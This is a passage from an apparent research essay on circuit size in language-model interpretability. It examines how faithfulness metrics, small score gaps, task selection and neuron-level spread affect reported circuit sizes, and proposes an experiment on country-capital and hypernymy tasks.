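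But circuits with different edges can do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divided subject–verb agreement prompts into three frequency bands and found a circuit for each. The edges specific to one band worked almost as well on the others, with an efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99 relative to a core common to all three. The circuits in Pythia-160M were also similar in size, averaging 92 edges for the low band and 109 for the high one. The agreement prompts that Hanna and colleagues used vary a lot in sentence structure, yet their circuit is fairly small, so variety in the prompts doesn't always add many edges.

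Leaving out the topic causes errors that may not show up in an average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) compared the hand-built IOI circuit with the full model on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. In the worst cases, the error varied considerably with the place and the object in the sentence, though neither should affect which name is right. To match the model on these prompts too, a circuit would probably need more parts.

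### Weak performance

GPT-2 small is bad at hypernymy, and this could make its circuit look large. Faithfulness divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, so a change of Δ*m* in the circuit's score changes its faithfulness by

$$\frac{\Delta m}{b-b'}.$$

The table applies this to the tasks that Hanna and colleagues scored by probability difference.

| Task | Clean score | Corrupted score | Gap | Effect of a 0.01 change |
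|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 3.6 points |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.32 | 3.1 points |
| Greater-Than, prices | 0.65 | −0.24 | 0.89 | 1.1 points |
| Greater-Than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 1.27 | 0.8 points |
| Greater-Than, number sequences | 0.90 | −0.75 | 1.65 | 0.6 points |

The same shortfall in score lowers faithfulness four and a half times as much on hypernymy as on Greater-Than. A circuit that scores 0.05 below the full model would be 96% faithful on Greater-Than but only 82% on hypernymy, which is below the usual target.

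Wu and Barez show how badly the score can behave when the gap is small. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scored 0.10 had a faithfulness of 2.15. They propose a score that treats errors in both directions alike and can't go below 0 or above 1:

$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{b-m}{b-b'}\right|,\,1\right).$$

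By this measure, the same circuit scores 0, because it misses the model's score by more than the whole gap.

A small gap alone doesn't explain why circuits would be consistently larger. It magnifies errors in both directions, so random errors should push some circuits over the target early. For circuits to be consistently larger, the errors would also have to be mostly negative, or the weak signal would have to make the search rank the edges badly, both of which are possible.

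Subject–verb agreement gives a better reason to doubt that weak performance explains the size of the hypernymy circuit. The gap for subject–verb agreement is 0.32, hardly larger than hypernymy's, yet its EAP-IG circuit already works quite well with about 250 edges. The hypernymy circuit is also large in newer models that nearly always name the right category. Weak performance may have added some edges in GPT-2 small, but it can't be the main reason for the circuit's size in every model.

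A low probability difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unsure of the category. Words such as "precious", "valuable" or "expensive" would also make sense after "diamonds, and other", and the probability they receive lowers the score for "gems" without making "vehicles" more likely. Logit difference would avoid this problem, but it is awkward to use when several answers are right.

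### Which tasks get studied

Researchers may have looked for circuits mainly where they expected to find small ones. Wang and colleagues preferred an interpretable algorithm, Hanna and colleagues left out tasks that were too hard for GPT-2 small, and Merullo and colleagues simplified the Colored Objects task. These choices were sensible, but they make the published tasks a poor sample of what language models do.

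Researchers can also select circuits after the search. The study of memorised text treated circuits with 5% or more of the edges as noisy and didn't verify them. If other researchers do the same, large circuits will be less likely to appear in the literature, and small circuits will seem more typical than they are.

MMLU, a general knowledge test that was not designed for circuit research, offers a rough check. Wu and Barez looked for a separate circuit for each of a set of its multiple-choice questions in a Llama model with 386,713 edges. Ordinary EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges just to beat a random selection on astronomy questions. When they searched on several versions of a question and kept the best circuit, 1.3% of the edges (about 5,000) recovered about 60% of the model's behaviour on average. Much of the apparent need for edges was therefore due to the search method.

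That result makes it less likely that compact circuits exist only for carefully chosen tasks. But 60% is well below the usual 85%, and each circuit had to work for only one question. Choosing the best of several circuits may also inflate the score.

Task selection affects any conclusion about tasks in general, but it can't explain the differences among the tasks researchers published. IOI was chosen for its clear algorithm, yet it usually has the largest circuit of the main three, and researchers published the hypernymy circuit despite its size. An algorithm that is easy to describe in words may still need many heads.

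### Spread inside the MLPs

Different neurons in the same few MLPs could store different capitals without adding edges to the circuit. In the toy model, *p* would then be close to zero for edges but well above zero for neurons.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the circuits for different prompts of the same task overlap, both in components and in neurons. They used six tasks, including IOI, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they formed one circuit from the highest-scoring 10% of components and another from the highest-scoring 10% of neurons. They then calculated the share of each circuit's parts that appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons.

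Qwen3 4B, for example, has 1,188 components and 350,208 MLP neurons. At the median rates, a prompt's circuit would have about 119 components, of which 105 are common to the task, and about 35,000 neurons, of which only about 1,400 are common to the task.

The neuron figure may exaggerate the difference. The researchers took the top 10% of neurons for each prompt, whether or not it needed that many, so many of the lower-ranked ones may be there by chance, and chance would almost never put the same neuron in half of the circuits. But the neuron circuits had much less in common than the component circuits at every size tested, from 1% to 30%, so the difference is probably real.

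Component circuits were also much less specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The component circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, mostly because they contained the same MLPs. A component count may therefore depend more on parts the model uses for many tasks than on the task being studied.

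The evidence is mixed on whether facts are the main source of this variety. If they were, copying tasks should reuse more neurons than knowledge tasks. One of the two tasks with the highest reuse involves copying a colour from the prompt, but the other is Boolean logic, and IOI doesn't stand out. Li and Subramani also found that IOI's common neurons mattered little for its performance, which is consistent with IOI depending mostly on attention heads.

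Coarse units could explain how so many capitals fit into 300 edges. They don't explain why hypernymy needs more connections between components, since the same MLPs could also hold the categories of words. Finer units also don't always reveal a larger circuit, as the gendered-pronoun circuit showed.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The tasks in existing studies differ in several ways at once. Hypernymy differs from country-capital recall in its facts, its corrupted prompts and how well GPT-2 small does on it. Researchers could test which of these differences affect circuit size by changing them one at a time within the capitals task.

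Researchers could first rank the 190 countries by the gap between the model's clean and corrupted scores, and divide them into an easier and a harder half. They would then take sets of 20 and 80 countries from each half. Twenty countries give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of a clean and a corrupted country. Using 380 pairs for the larger sets too would keep the amount of data fixed, so that only the number of facts changes.

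Each set would then appear in two versions, making eight conditions in total. In one version, the clean and corrupted prompts share a template. In the other, the corrupted prompt uses a different template with the same number of tokens, so less of the grammar cancels out.

| Explanation | What should make the circuit grow | A useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact needs its own parts | 80 countries instead of 20 | using 80 names instead of 20 in IOI, which should add nothing |
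| The corrupted prompt cancels work | a corrupted prompt with another template | many templates, with each corrupted prompt matching its clean one |
| Weak performance inflates size | harder countries | making Greater-Than look weaker without changing the model |

The template control tests whether variety alone adds edges. IOI would be a good task on which to repeat it, because *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, already has IOI prompts in 43 templates with eight kinds of altered prompt. The changes of word order and wording in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* could also be used for this.

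The last control divides all the logits by a number *T* above 1 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. Every head and MLP still does what it did before, but the probability difference shrinks. Researchers could raise *T* until Greater-Than's gap falls from 1.27 to hypernymy's 0.28, and then repeat the search. If the circuit became much larger, the cause would have to be the measurement, since the model's computation would be unchanged.

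EAP-IG might do worse on harder countries because of how the method itself works, so Edge Pruning or exact patching would be safer. Harder countries may also have longer names, so the sets should match in the number of tokens. Because a circuit's size depends on the faithfulness target, the comparison should use whole curves of size against faithfulness and be repeated with several random sets of countries.

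Average faithfulness also wouldn't show whether a circuit covers all 80 countries, because the circuit could outperform the full model on half of them and fail on the rest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out this risk for IOI. Scores for each country would reveal such failures.

The same design would work for hypernymy, where the number of categories and the number of words in each can also be varied separately. If 20 categories need many more edges than 5, but extra words in the same categories add few, the categories probably have separate routes. If neither change adds many edges, the circuit must be large for a reason that already applies to a handful of words.
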